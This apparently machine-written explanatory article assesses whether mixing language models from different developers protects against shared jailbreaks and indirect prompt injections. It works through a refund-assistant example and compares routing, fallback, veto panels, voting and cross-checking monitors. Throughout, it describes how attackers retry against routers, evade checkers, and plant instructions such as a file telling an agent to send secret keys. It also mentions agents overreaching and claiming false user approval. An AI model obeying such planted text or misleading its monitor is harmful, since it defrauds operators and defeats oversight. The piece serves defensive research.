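# Mixing AI models from several developers as protection against shared jailbreaks

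## What mixing developers' models is meant to prevent

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to what it reads and can also take actions through other software. Most organisations don't train their own but build products on a model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some combine models from two or more developers in one product. Price and continuity of service are ordinary reasons to do this, and security is another. An attack that works on one developer's model may fail on another's, so a system that uses both could withstand an attack that would defeat the first alone.

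### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections

Developers use training and written instructions to stop their models from doing certain things, such as helping people make weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do them anyway. *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), a disclosure from the security company HiddenLayer, calls a jailbreak universal if it can get any kind of harmful content from a particular model, and transferable if it works on any model. These properties are separate, and mixing developers' models is relevant only to transferability. A universal jailbreak that works on only one developer's models is a serious problem for that developer, but an organisation that also uses another developer's model may be able to contain it.

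In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, rather than typing them to the model directly, so the attacker does not need an account with the product. The model receives the user's request and that material as one run of text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which parts it should obey.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives an idea of how much this route matters. The security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight developers. The models worked as agents with access to simulated tools in 44 mock deployments, including customer support. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. When the goal was to make the agent carry out a forbidden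 action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is wide.

A breach is one successful attack against one model or system, as decided by a stated judge. In the competition, AI systems gave the first verdict and human experts could hear appeals. The attack success rate is the share of a stated set of attacks that end in a breach, and it can vary severalfold depending on the set chosen. Participants achieved about 62,000 breaches in some 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, but the paper reports an overall rate of 12.7% because it counts user sessions instead of attempts.

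Products built on the same model share its weaknesses. Their instructions differ, and perhaps the filters around the model do too, but the same trained network processes the attack in each of them. McCauley and colleagues instructed a mock healthcare chatbot to answer every request for medical advice with a fixed refusal, and their attack got past those instructions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, expected consumer products to add robust safeguards to those of the underlying models, but every product it tested was vulnerable to jailbreaking.

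A jailbreak can also affect all those products without anyone using it against them. In the summer of 2026, Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted the model's export, and users went without it for three weeks, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026), and Techzine agreed that it was minor. A product with a second developer's model could have kept running. Mixing models can therefore protect a product against the loss of a supplier, but this case is not evidence that the second model would have stopped an attack.

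### Jailbreaks that worked across developers

HiddenLayer's disclosure, published on 24 April 2025, lists 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, and the attack worked on all of them. It needed adjustments, which McCauley and colleagues describe as minor, for only three models: OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. The disclosure records no response from any developer. Its table has a yes for each model but no success rates, so it shows that the attack could work on each model, but not how often it did. HiddenLayer also sells a product that the post recommends as a remedy. The models were not all independent, since Microsoft's Copilot relied on OpenAI's models at the time.

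The CERT Coordination Center published a second disclosure a day later, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The center, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. David Kuzsmar reported the first jailbreak, "Inception", which affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which affected the same services except Meta AI. Each jailbreak worked with almost identical wording on all the services it affected. The center rated both as low in severity on their own, but considered them more serious because they worked across developers.

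The developers' responses are harder to establish. The center notified most of them on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. When it last revised the notice, on 29 April, it included a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving the model's protections. The center listed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as having sent no statement. Elsewhere in the notice, however, it wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. Customers could not tell from the notice which companies had fixed what.

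Fixes also don't always last. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item from December, relays a security researcher's claim in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that Claude was still vulnerable to the jailbreak he calls Inception, with exactly the same prompts, after Anthropic had marked his report as resolved. This is one man's claim, reported second-hand, but it agrees with a finding by researchers at Ben-Gurion University, reported by Futurism, that a technique more than seven months old still worked on many leading models.

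AVID (2026), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes another jailbreak, reported on 19 February 2026, that affected models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Newer versions had already replaced many of these models. In August, *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) described a jailbreak that worked on models from xAI and Google.

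These cases establish that shared jailbreaks exist, recur, and can remain usable for months. They do not show that most jailbreaks transfer, because researchers publicise this kind of attack for working on many models, and an attack that works on only one attracts less attention. McCauley and colleagues themselves wrote that earlier bypasses were "almost never transferable". Measurement is needed to establish how common shared jailbreaks are.

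### An assistant that can issue refunds

An online retailer, for example, might use an assistant that reads customers' emails, can issue refunds, and handles one million requests a month. Anyone can email the assistant, and an email that contains instructions for the model is an indirect prompt injection. A breach here is a refund that the retailer's rules forbid, and the retailer can identify one from its order and payment records.

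The volume of traffic helps the attacker, because one hundred attempts make up only one ten-thousandth of a month's total. Each attempt takes no more than an email, and once a text works, other people can copy it. The retailer uses one developer's model, model A, and wonders whether adding model B from another developer would make it less exposed.

### Three meanings of exposure

"Less exposed" can mean at least three things, and arguments for mixing often move from one to another without notice.

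Mixing models can be meant to reduce the share of requests that one known jailbreak reaches. Suppose a retailer uses model A to handle all its email, one million requests a month, and a text that breaches A begins to circulate. The text can work on any of those requests. If the retailer sends half of its email to model B, and the text fails there, it can work on only 500,000. If the text breaches both models, the split doesn't help. The split also exposes half of the email to every text that breaches only B, which was no risk to the retailer before. Dividing the traffic therefore makes total exposure less likely and partial exposure more likely. Whether average exposure goes up or down depends on how often B is breached compared with A.

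Exposure can also mean the chance that a persistent attacker gets through at least once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one breach in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for one hundred. Real attempts are not independent. Someone who keeps sending the same text does worse than the formula predicts, while an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence, may do much better.

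Published tests suggest that a persistent attacker can get past most models' safeguards. In the Gray Swan competition's follow-up tests, most agents violated their rules for nearly all the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. These queries came from a curated collection of attacks that had already worked, so an attacker starting from nothing would need longer. Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted fully. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies said his team had jailbroken every model it tried, though the latest models of some developers took about 30 minutes and those of others about five hours.

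Last, exposure can mean the chance that everything fails at the same time. The measure for this is the joint failure rate, the share of all attacks in a set that breach every model in a combination. It follows from two other figures. The transfer rate is the share of the attacks breaching one model that also breach another when replayed unchanged. For two models,

joint failure rate = attack success rate on A × transfer rate from A to B.

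If models A and B each fail on 10% of a set of attacks, their joint failure rate, the share of attacks that breach both, could be anywhere from 1% if their failures are independent to 10% if they fail on exactly the same attacks. If 60% of the attacks that breach A also breach B, the joint rate is 6%. Low attack success rates on each model therefore reveal little about the pair until someone has run the same attacks on both.

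A single change can improve one of these measures and worsen another. Suppose an attempt breaches A with a probability of 1% and B with a probability of 3%, and the retailer switches from using only A to sending each email to one of the two at random. The average probability of a breach rises to 2%, and the chance of at least one breach in a hundred independent attempts rises from 63% to 87%. But the chance that one text defeats the whole system may well fall, because the text must now work on both models. For refunds of €40, the weaker protection against an attacker who keeps trying may matter more. For an assistant that could release an entire customer database, a single breach would already amount to a system-wide failure.

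### The argument as a chain of claims

The case for mixing developers' models rests on five claims:

1. Attacks do not all transfer from one developer's models to another's.
2. The failures that remain overlap little, so that few attacks breach every model.
3. The arrangement of the models makes use of the difference between them.
4. An attacker cannot cheaply beat all the models.
5. The additions do not open more holes than they close.

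There is good evidence that not all attacks transfer between models. The researcher in iGuRu.gr's account had described seven jailbreaks of large language models, two of which worked on Claude. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL found that different older models were vulnerable to different prompt templates, according to EPFL's *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?* But models can share many vulnerabilities even if some attacks don't transfer. In the example above, 40% of the attacks that breach A fail on B, yet the joint failure rate is still six times what it would be if the models failed independently. The organisers of the agent competition took the transfer they observed as a sign of shared underlying vulnerabilities and warned of correlated failures across different AI systems.

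Even two models that never failed on the same attack would not automatically protect the retailer. If the system sends an email only to A and carries out whatever A decides, B cannot stop the refund, even if it would have judged the email better. The difference between the models protects each individual request only if a second model must agree before the system acts.

The argument looks weakest on how much effort mixing models adds for the attacker. The EPFL researchers found that each model had its own vulnerable points, adapted their template to each, and reached a 100% success rate on every one of more than a dozen models, over a set of 50 harmful requests. This is evidence both that attacks differ from model to model and that an attacker can adjust for the differences. Davies's figures suggest how long that might take. If an attack succeeds when either of two models fails, the attacker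 needs only the 30 minutes it takes to beat the weaker one. If both must fail on the same request, beating them separately would take about five and a half hours, but the total could be lower if work on one model helped with the other, or higher if a single text that beats both is hard to construct. These times come from specialists attacking safeguards against other kinds of misuse, so they are not a forecast for a refund assistant.

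To add model B, which comes from a second company, the retailer would have to give it access to customers' emails and perhaps to the refund function, and maintain the software that connects the two models. Each of these adds something that can be attacked or misconfigured. If model B can block refunds, it will also block some that customers are owed. The retailer needs to weigh these drawbacks against the breaches that model B prevents, which it can count only by attacking the whole system with and without model B.

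## Choosing how to combine the models

How much a second developer's model protects a system depends on how the system uses its answer. An organisation can send each request to one model, try a second model only when the first refuses, require every model to agree, let a majority decide, or have one model inspect another's work. With the same models and attacks, some of these arrangements let through fewer attacks than a single model would, and others let through more.

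### How often two models fail together

Suppose an organisation runs the same attacks against two models, and a share *p₁* of them breaches the first and *p₂* the second. The joint failure rate is then

joint failure = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where *r* is the correlation between the breaches. It is 0 if the failures are independent and rises as the models fail on more of the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this identity to safeguards stacked around a single model, but it holds for any two components that receive the same input.

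If 10% of the attacks breach each model and *r* is 0.5, the first term is 1% and the second is 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5%, so the joint failure rate is 5.5%. The transfer rate is then 55% in both directions. The table applies these figures to the arrangements in which every model receives the same request.

| Arrangement | An attack must breach | Attacks that succeed if r = 0.5 | Attacks that succeed if failures are independent |
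|---|---|---|---|
| One model | that model | 10% | 10% |
| Even random routing | the model that receives it | 10% on average | 10% on average |
| Refusal fallback | either model | 14.5% | 19% |
| Veto panel of two | both models | 5.5% | 1% |
| Majority vote of three | at least two models | 5.5% to 14.5% | 2.8% |

Cross-checking has no row in the table because the checker often receives something other than the original request. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the related point that when components run in sequence, one can alter what the next receives. If model A summarises an email and model B reads only the summary, the identity no longer applies to the pair.

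The correlation is also a poor way to compare pairs of models, because it can reach 1 only if both have the same breach rate. If attacks breach A 10% of the time and B 2%, the joint failure rate cannot exceed 2%, which limits *r* to about 0.43. For this pair, a correlation of 0.4 would mean that 94% of the attacks that breach B also breach A. For two models that are each breached 10% of the time, the same correlation would mean that 46% of the attacks that breach one also breach the other. Someone choosing between pairs should therefore compare their joint failure rates.

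### Routing

With routing, an attack has to breach only the model that receives it. If *w* is A's share of the traffic, the average breach rate is w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂. This formula does not include the correlation, so two models that never failed on the same attack would do no better on average than two copies of the same model.

Routing changes how losses are distributed across attacks. In the example with an even split, 5.5% of attacks work on all the traffic, 9% work on half of it and 85.5% work on none. If the organisation used only A, 10% would work on all of it. In both cases, an attack works on 10% of the traffic on average. An organisation that fears one large loss more than frequent small ones might still prefer to split its traffic, but a split has little value for the retailer with its €40 refunds.

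Now suppose that a jailbreak which always beats A is already circulating. On average it reaches

w + (1 − w)t

of the traffic, where *t* is the transfer rate from A to B. With an even split and a transfer rate of 55%, that is 77.5%, or 775,000 of the retailer's million monthly requests. This is an average over many such jailbreaks, and one that always fails on B still reaches half. The retailer could lower *w* and send most of its email to B, but it would then be more exposed to jailbreaks that beat B.

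Even half the traffic is protected only if the attacker gives up after one attempt. If the system picks between two models with equal probability each time, a jailbreak that works only on model A has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of reaching A within three attempts and a 99.9% chance within ten.

The usual remedy is to pin each user to one model, so that someone assigned to B gains nothing by sending the same text again. But an attacker with three accounts is back to an 87.5% chance of reaching A, and email addresses are free to create. The retailer would do better to pin by order number, because each new draw would then require a purchase. Pinning also offers no protection against attackers among the half of users assigned to A. If the text circulates, it works for all of them every time. In products where the attacker and the user are different people, such as an assistant that reads employees'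 inboxes, the attacker can write to many users at once and wait for those pinned to A. Pinning also makes it easier for attackers to learn from failed attempts, because they face the same model each time.

Some routers choose a model based on the request's content, for example to send simple questions to a cheaper model. An attacker's wording may then influence which model receives the attack.

### Refusal fallback

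Refusal fallback sends requests that model A refuses to model B. Organisations may want to do this because A sometimes refuses harmless requests, which annoys customers. But it also gives attacks that A correctly refuses another chance with B, so an attack succeeds if it breaches either model. In the example, the success rate is 10% + 10% − 5.5%, or 14.5%.

Refusal fallback is less secure when the models fail on different attacks. If each model failed on 10% of attacks and the failures were independent, 19% of attacks would succeed. If both models failed on exactly the same attacks, the figure would be 10%, the same as for one model. An organisation that picked two very different models for security and connected them by refusal fallback would therefore be more exposed than if it had picked similar ones.

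The 14.5% figure is correct only if A refuses every attack that fails to breach it. But a model often resists an indirect prompt injection without refusing, for example by ignoring the hostile instructions and answering the rest of the email. B then doesn't receive the email, so the true rate is between 10% and 14.5%.

An organisation may also send refused requests to a second model without intending to. Software that switches to another developer's model during outages needs a rule for recognising a failed call, and a loose rule could count a refusal as a failure. Switching only when the first service is unavailable avoids this. Refused requests that seem worth answering can go to a member of staff.

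### Veto panels

A veto panel stops a request if any member objects, so an attack has to get past all of them. In the example, 10% of attacks succeed against one model and 5.5% against two, compared with 1% against two if their failures were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlation reduces the benefit of a second member without removing it. Here, the second member stops the 45% of the first member's breaches that do not transfer, or 4.5% of all attacks.

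A veto panel lets through no more attacks than its strongest member would alone, because every successful attack must get past that member too. Adding a weak second model therefore does not let in more attacks of this kind, though it does cost money and cause false refusals.

The benefit of adding a third model is harder to predict. If three models each have a breach rate of 10% and each pair has a joint failure rate of 5.5%, the share of attacks that beats all three can be anything from 1% to 5.5%. At the upper end, the third model adds no protection. Finding the actual figure for a particular panel requires testing all three models on the same attacks.

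The designer must also decide what counts as an objection. In a chatbot, a refusal is an obvious choice. In the refund assistant, model B might ignore a hostile instruction without mentioning it, and a system that waited for B to object would still pay. The retailer would need to ask each model separately whether to refund the customer and how much, and pay only if the answers matched.

The question the panel is asked also matters. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six widely used models on about 350 safety prompts in six languages. The models often judged the same input differently, and how much they disagreed depended on the safety criterion. They were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. Disagreement that has nothing to do with attacks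 is not useful diversity, because under a veto each member's mistaken objections block harmless requests. Models have less room to disagree about whether an order is still within its return period than about whether an email looks safe.

### Majority voting

With three models and a majority vote, an attack has to get past at least two. If each model fails independently on 10% of attacks, exactly two fail on 2.7% of attacks (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) and all three fail on 0.1%, so 2.8% get through. If any one model could veto a request, only 0.1% would get through, but a majority vote keeps one mistaken objection from blocking a harmless request.

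When the models' failures are correlated, the failure rate of a majority vote depends on how those failures overlap. Suppose three models each fail on 10% of attacks, and each pair fails together on 5.5%. If every attack that beats two models also beats the third, the vote fails on 5.5% of attacks. If most attacks that beat two models don't beat the third, the vote can fail on as many as 14.5%, which is worse than using one model.

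A vote can also be less secure than its best model, even when the models fail independently. If attacks breach A 1% of the time and B and C 10% of the time each, the vote fails on 1.2% of attacks, because B and C can outvote A. The retailer would be slightly less secure than if it had paid only for A.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a real example of this effect, though with legal questions instead of attacks. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly 98.4% of the time, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

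Majority voting across different models can make attacks much less successful. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested attacks that manipulate models used to grade other models' answers. His attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against a small open-weight model, Gemma-3-4B, but only 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven models from different families that voted by majority.

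Maloyan attributes the gain to the committee's variety. He notes that the Condorcet jury theorem, the classic argument for voting, does not apply to Gemma because it requires each member to be right more than half the time. When members are weaker than that, voting raises the failure rate. Three independent judges that each failed on 73.8% of attacks would together fail on 83%. The other members must therefore have resisted many of the attacks that succeeded against Gemma. But Gemma was the most vulnerable open-weight model he tested. Adding stronger judges to a weak one would lower the breach rate even if they all came from one developer, so the 54.5-point fall does not measure the effect of diversity alone.

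*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) reported smaller gains. The researchers, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, had several models judge whether a prompt was an attack and combined their weighted scores. Some pairs did modestly better than one model on a measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms, but performance often fell as more models were added. The researchers concluded that the choice of models mattered more than the number.

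A vote also needs answers that a program can count. "Refund" and "don't refund" are easy to count, but three differently worded letters to a customer are not. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes an alternative by Chen and colleagues, who collect answers from several models and select one that is both helpful and harmless. An attack on this arrangement has to breach only one model if the selection step then picks the harmful answer. Most of the protection therefore depends on the selection step, which acts as a checker.

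### Cross-checking

In cross-checking, model A handles the request and model B inspects the input or the result before anything takes effect. An attack has to get past both models, and how hard it is to get past B depends largely on what B receives.

**The attacker's text.** A checker that reads the incoming email can stop an attack before A acts on it. Le and colleagues found that the model Singapore uses to screen messages to its public-service chatbots caught 86.8% of 159 attack prompts, and a newer model caught 91.8%. However, an automated tool had refined those prompts against the chatbots but not against the screening models. An attacker who knows about the checker can write one email to fool both models. The overlap between this checker's failures and A's matters as much as it does for a member of a veto panel.

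A checker that receives only A's output reads the attacker's words only where A repeats them. It can also recognise harm that the request concealed. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a guard model classed a prompt as safe when shown it alone, but as unsafe when also shown the answer. However, A writes the output, and a breached A may write something that persuades the checker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as the reason that the checker in the company's programming agent does not see the agent's own explanations. The agent might claim, for instance, that the user had already approved a deletion.

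Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's comments or the files and web pages it has read. If a file contains an instruction to send secret keys to an outside address, the checker never reads it, but can still block the resulting command because the user didn't ask for it. Google's Chrome browser has a similar component, a "critic" that receives only metadata about each action the browsing agent proposes and can veto it (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). A separate classifier reads the web pages. Parker gives no success rates for either.

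Anthropic's figures cover dangerous actions in general, not attacks on the checker. The checker missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of the user's consent as sufficient.

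Withholding information from the checker can make an agent's actions harder to judge. If an agent wants to cancel a job that the user never named, the checker cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it. But the checker did worse on cases of overreach when Anthropic added the agent's comments and the results of its tools. When Anthropic removed the user's messages, the checker missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

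Context that an attacker is less able to write seems a better addition. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real programming sessions. Anthropic then gave the checker more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The checker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on a collection that included attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

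The retailer can't copy these designs unchanged, because they rely on instructions from a programmer or web user that the checker can treat as genuine. The customer's email is both the request and the possible attack, so Model B would need to compare the refund with the order record, the payment history and the retailer's rules instead. If those rules are exact, ordinary software can make the comparison. The retailer needs a model only for cases that call for judgement, such as whether an item arrived damaged, and in those cases the checker usually has to look at something the customer wrote or photographed.

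A checker must also limit retries. In both Claude Code and Chrome, a rejected agent can propose another action, and the hostile text may still be influencing it. If a checker misses 5.7% of forbidden actions and attempts are independent, at least one of three forbidden actions will get through about 16% of the time. Claude Code stops or turns to the user after three consecutive rejections or 20 in total.

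### Whether the checker should come from another developer

Anthropic's checker runs on one of its own models, and Google built Chrome's critic with Gemini, the model family that also plans the agent's actions. Both companies rely on restricting what the checker reads rather than on using a second developer's model. An organisation can therefore get some of the benefit of cross-checking from a single supplier.

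A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how large that part can be. The testers ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each against programming agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without a checker, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own checker reduced that to 5.83%, a fall of about 70%. For Anthropic's models, success fell from an average of 0.09% to none in 720 attempts, too small a change to reveal much about the checker. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and the testers left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic adds that OpenAI had since released a new version of its checker.

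The best evidence for using a checker from another model family comes from ordinary problem-solving. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check answers to mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. They measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the original model's answers overall. Accuracy improved most when the checker came from another model family and least when a model checked its own answers. Strong models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a closely related model.

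Two model families can come from the same developer, however. Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, both from Alibaba, as separate families, and put base models in a different family from versions that had gone through further training. Their result supports choosing a checker that reasons differently, and buying from another company is only one way to get that. The company does seem to matter somewhat. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they come from the same company. The difference was 6.6 percentage points in a comparison of 349 models and 2.2 points in one of 71, after allowing for other shared characteristics. More accurate models also chose the same wrong answer more often when they both erred, whichever company made them.

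Two benchmarks found little sign that AI judges favour their own model family in safety judgments. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests child safety, found no strong pattern of judges being lenient towards their own family's answers. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had an OpenAI model and a Google model judge the same mental health conversations. The two judges agreed about equally often on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (60.3%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 (61.9%). If the OpenAI judge had favoured OpenAI's models, its verdicts on GPT-3.5 should have differed more from the Google judge's.

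A checker that isn't lenient toward a model from the same developer can still be fooled by the same hostile email. Using another developer's model as the checker therefore seems most worthwhile when the checker has to read the attacker's text. When it receives only a proposed refund and an order record, how accurately it judges the refund probably matters more than who developed the checker. None of these works compared equally capable checkers from the agent's own developer and from another, using the same agent and the same attacks, so the size of the advantage under attack remains a guess.

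### Small models as an early warning

A veto panel works better when attacks fail to transfer between models, whereas a design that Cai and colleagues published in May 2026 makes use of transfer. A very small "draft" model answers each prompt before it reaches the large model. If the prompt is a jailbreak, the small model will often produce something unsafe, which exposes the attack.

In the main tests, the draft model had 125 or 135 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a trained network, while the largest models it protected had about 70 billion. The draft model generated 20 answers to each prompt, and LlamaGuard 2, a guard model, labelled each answer safe or unsafe in light of the prompt. If more than 15% of the answers (at least four of the 20) were labelled unsafe, the system refused the request. Otherwise it passed the original prompt to the large model. Refusals by the draft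 model also counted as signs of a harmful prompt, and users never received the drafts.

The design can work even if some jailbreaks fail on the small model and others succeed only some of the time. Cai and colleagues first created 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large open-weight models and replayed them on six small ones. Many jailbreaks led the small models to write something unsafe at least occasionally, while harmless prompts almost never did, so a few unsafe drafts out of 20 were enough to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

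The researchers compared their design with two LlamaGuard 2 setups, one reading only the prompt and the other reading the prompt and the large model's finished answer. Using drafts reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with the first setup and 17.38% compared with the second. The 17.38% figure had a standard deviation of 44.65, so in some configurations using drafts probably missed more attacks than the second setup. All three versions handled about 98% of harmless prompts correctly.

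The draft system took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the prompt-only guard. Waiting for the large model's answer took far longer, up to 334 seconds in one case. The tests ran on a single type of graphics processor. The time saved would be smaller with a commercial service that answers in a few seconds.

The design helped most against attacks that transferred well. Jailbreaks from one automated method also worked on some small models up to 88% of the time, and with one draft model the design reduced misses for that method by 57% compared with the prompt-only guard. For another method, most transfer rates were below 20%, and the reduction was 7.74%. The design is thus weakest against attacks tailored to one large model, which a veto panel with a second large model should be good at stopping. The two could complement each other, although Cai and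 colleagues did not test combining them.

The design may be of limited use for the refund assistant. The tests used requests for harmful text, and a model this small might be unable to follow an email's instructions to issue a refund. It would then not flag an email that a larger model would obey.

An adaptive attacker would look for a prompt that breaches the large model but leaves the small one harmless. Cai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the models split text into different units, which makes it harder to optimise a prompt against both at once. That argument does not apply to an attacker who rewrites a prompt by hand and watches which versions get through. The researchers did not test either kind of adaptive attack.

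## Reading the published transfer rates

Published transfer rates between models run from 0% to 81%, and both extremes come from the same experiment. Much of the spread reflects how researchers collected their attacks and what they counted, so a figure from one study may not hold for other models or kinds of attack.

### The 2026 indirect prompt injection competition

Gray Swan AI, which ran the 2025 agent competition, later held one on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in three weeks. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a particular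 harmful action without revealing it in its final reply to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To measure transfer, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They replayed each attack once on 15 models: the original 13, Gemini 3 Pro and a variant of Moonshot's Kimi K2. Four models that cannot process images received only 2,449 of the attacks. The table gives the results for attacks from six of the source models.

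| Attacks that had beaten | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (repeat) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | more than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

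With 276 attacks, a rate that rounds to 0% means at most one success. At least a third of the Qwen attacks failed, as written, on every closed model (one whose developer keeps the trained network private), and the organisers released 95 of these.

The averages for each target are less informative because the weaker models supplied most of the attacks (344 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro) and each model's average includes the attacks that had already succeeded on it. Across the whole collection, 2.5% of attacks succeeded on Opus and 53% on Qwen. The rates in the table imply that attacks from Opus and Sonnet account for at least 40 of the roughly 67 successes on Opus. Attacks from other developers' models therefore succeeded on Opus at most about 1.2% of the time.

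Several conditions of the competition affect how far these figures apply elsewhere. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters normally used with some of the models, so the results describe models rather than finished products. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's authors, and Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition. However, participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they are unlikely to have favoured any developer.

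An attack counts as successful in the published rates only if the assistant also hides the harmful action, but a forbidden refund costs the retailer money whether or not the refund assistant mentions it. About 16% of attempts made Gemini 2.5 Pro carry out the harmful action, but only about half of those also passed the test for concealment. For Opus, 24% of the harmful actions passed, which implies that roughly 2% of attempts produced one, four times the published success rate. Transfer rates that ignored concealment would be at least as high as the published ones in nearly all the scenarios.

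### Why transfer runs mostly in one direction

Part of the asymmetry is arithmetic. The joint failure rate of two models is the same whichever one the calculation starts from, so

success rate on A × transfer rate from A to B = success rate on B × transfer rate from B to A.

In the competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, even if every attack that beat Opus also beat Gemini, at most 5.9% of the attacks that beat Gemini could also beat Opus. This limit is approximate because participants attacked the models separately, but any pair this unequal will have a low transfer rate from the weaker model to the stronger one.

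The arithmetic does not explain why attacks that worked on Opus also worked so often on other models. They succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model, including Gemini 3 Pro, where only 16% of all attacks in the collection succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Alternatively, Opus may have stopped all but the best-made attacks, and well-made attacks may tend to work on many models. The competition's results are consistent with both explanations.

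The same one-way tendency appears outside this competition. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed automatically generated jailbreaks among open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network, and found that templates that worked on smaller or different models were much less effective on the largest one.

When one model in a pair is easier to breach than the other, the benefit of combining them depends on which one the organisation already has. Suppose, using the competition's rates, that the retailer uses Opus and adds Gemini 2.5 Pro with a veto. Of the 0.5% of attacks that breach Opus, between 44% and 81% would also breach Gemini, so the success rate would fall to between 0.2% and 0.4%. If the retailer instead starts with Gemini and adds Opus, the rate would fall from 8.5% to the same 0.2–0.4%, but most of that drop would come from Opus's lower breach rate rather than from combining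 the models, since replacing Gemini with Opus would bring the rate down to 0.5%. If the retailer split its email evenly between the two, the average would be 4.5%, nine times the rate for Opus alone.

The direction of transfer also determines which leaked attacks are dangerous. An attack that beats the stronger model has a good chance of beating both, while one written for the weaker model will rarely get past the stronger model's veto. An attacker who knows which models a panel contains therefore has reason to start with the stronger one.

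### Comparing a second model with a second try

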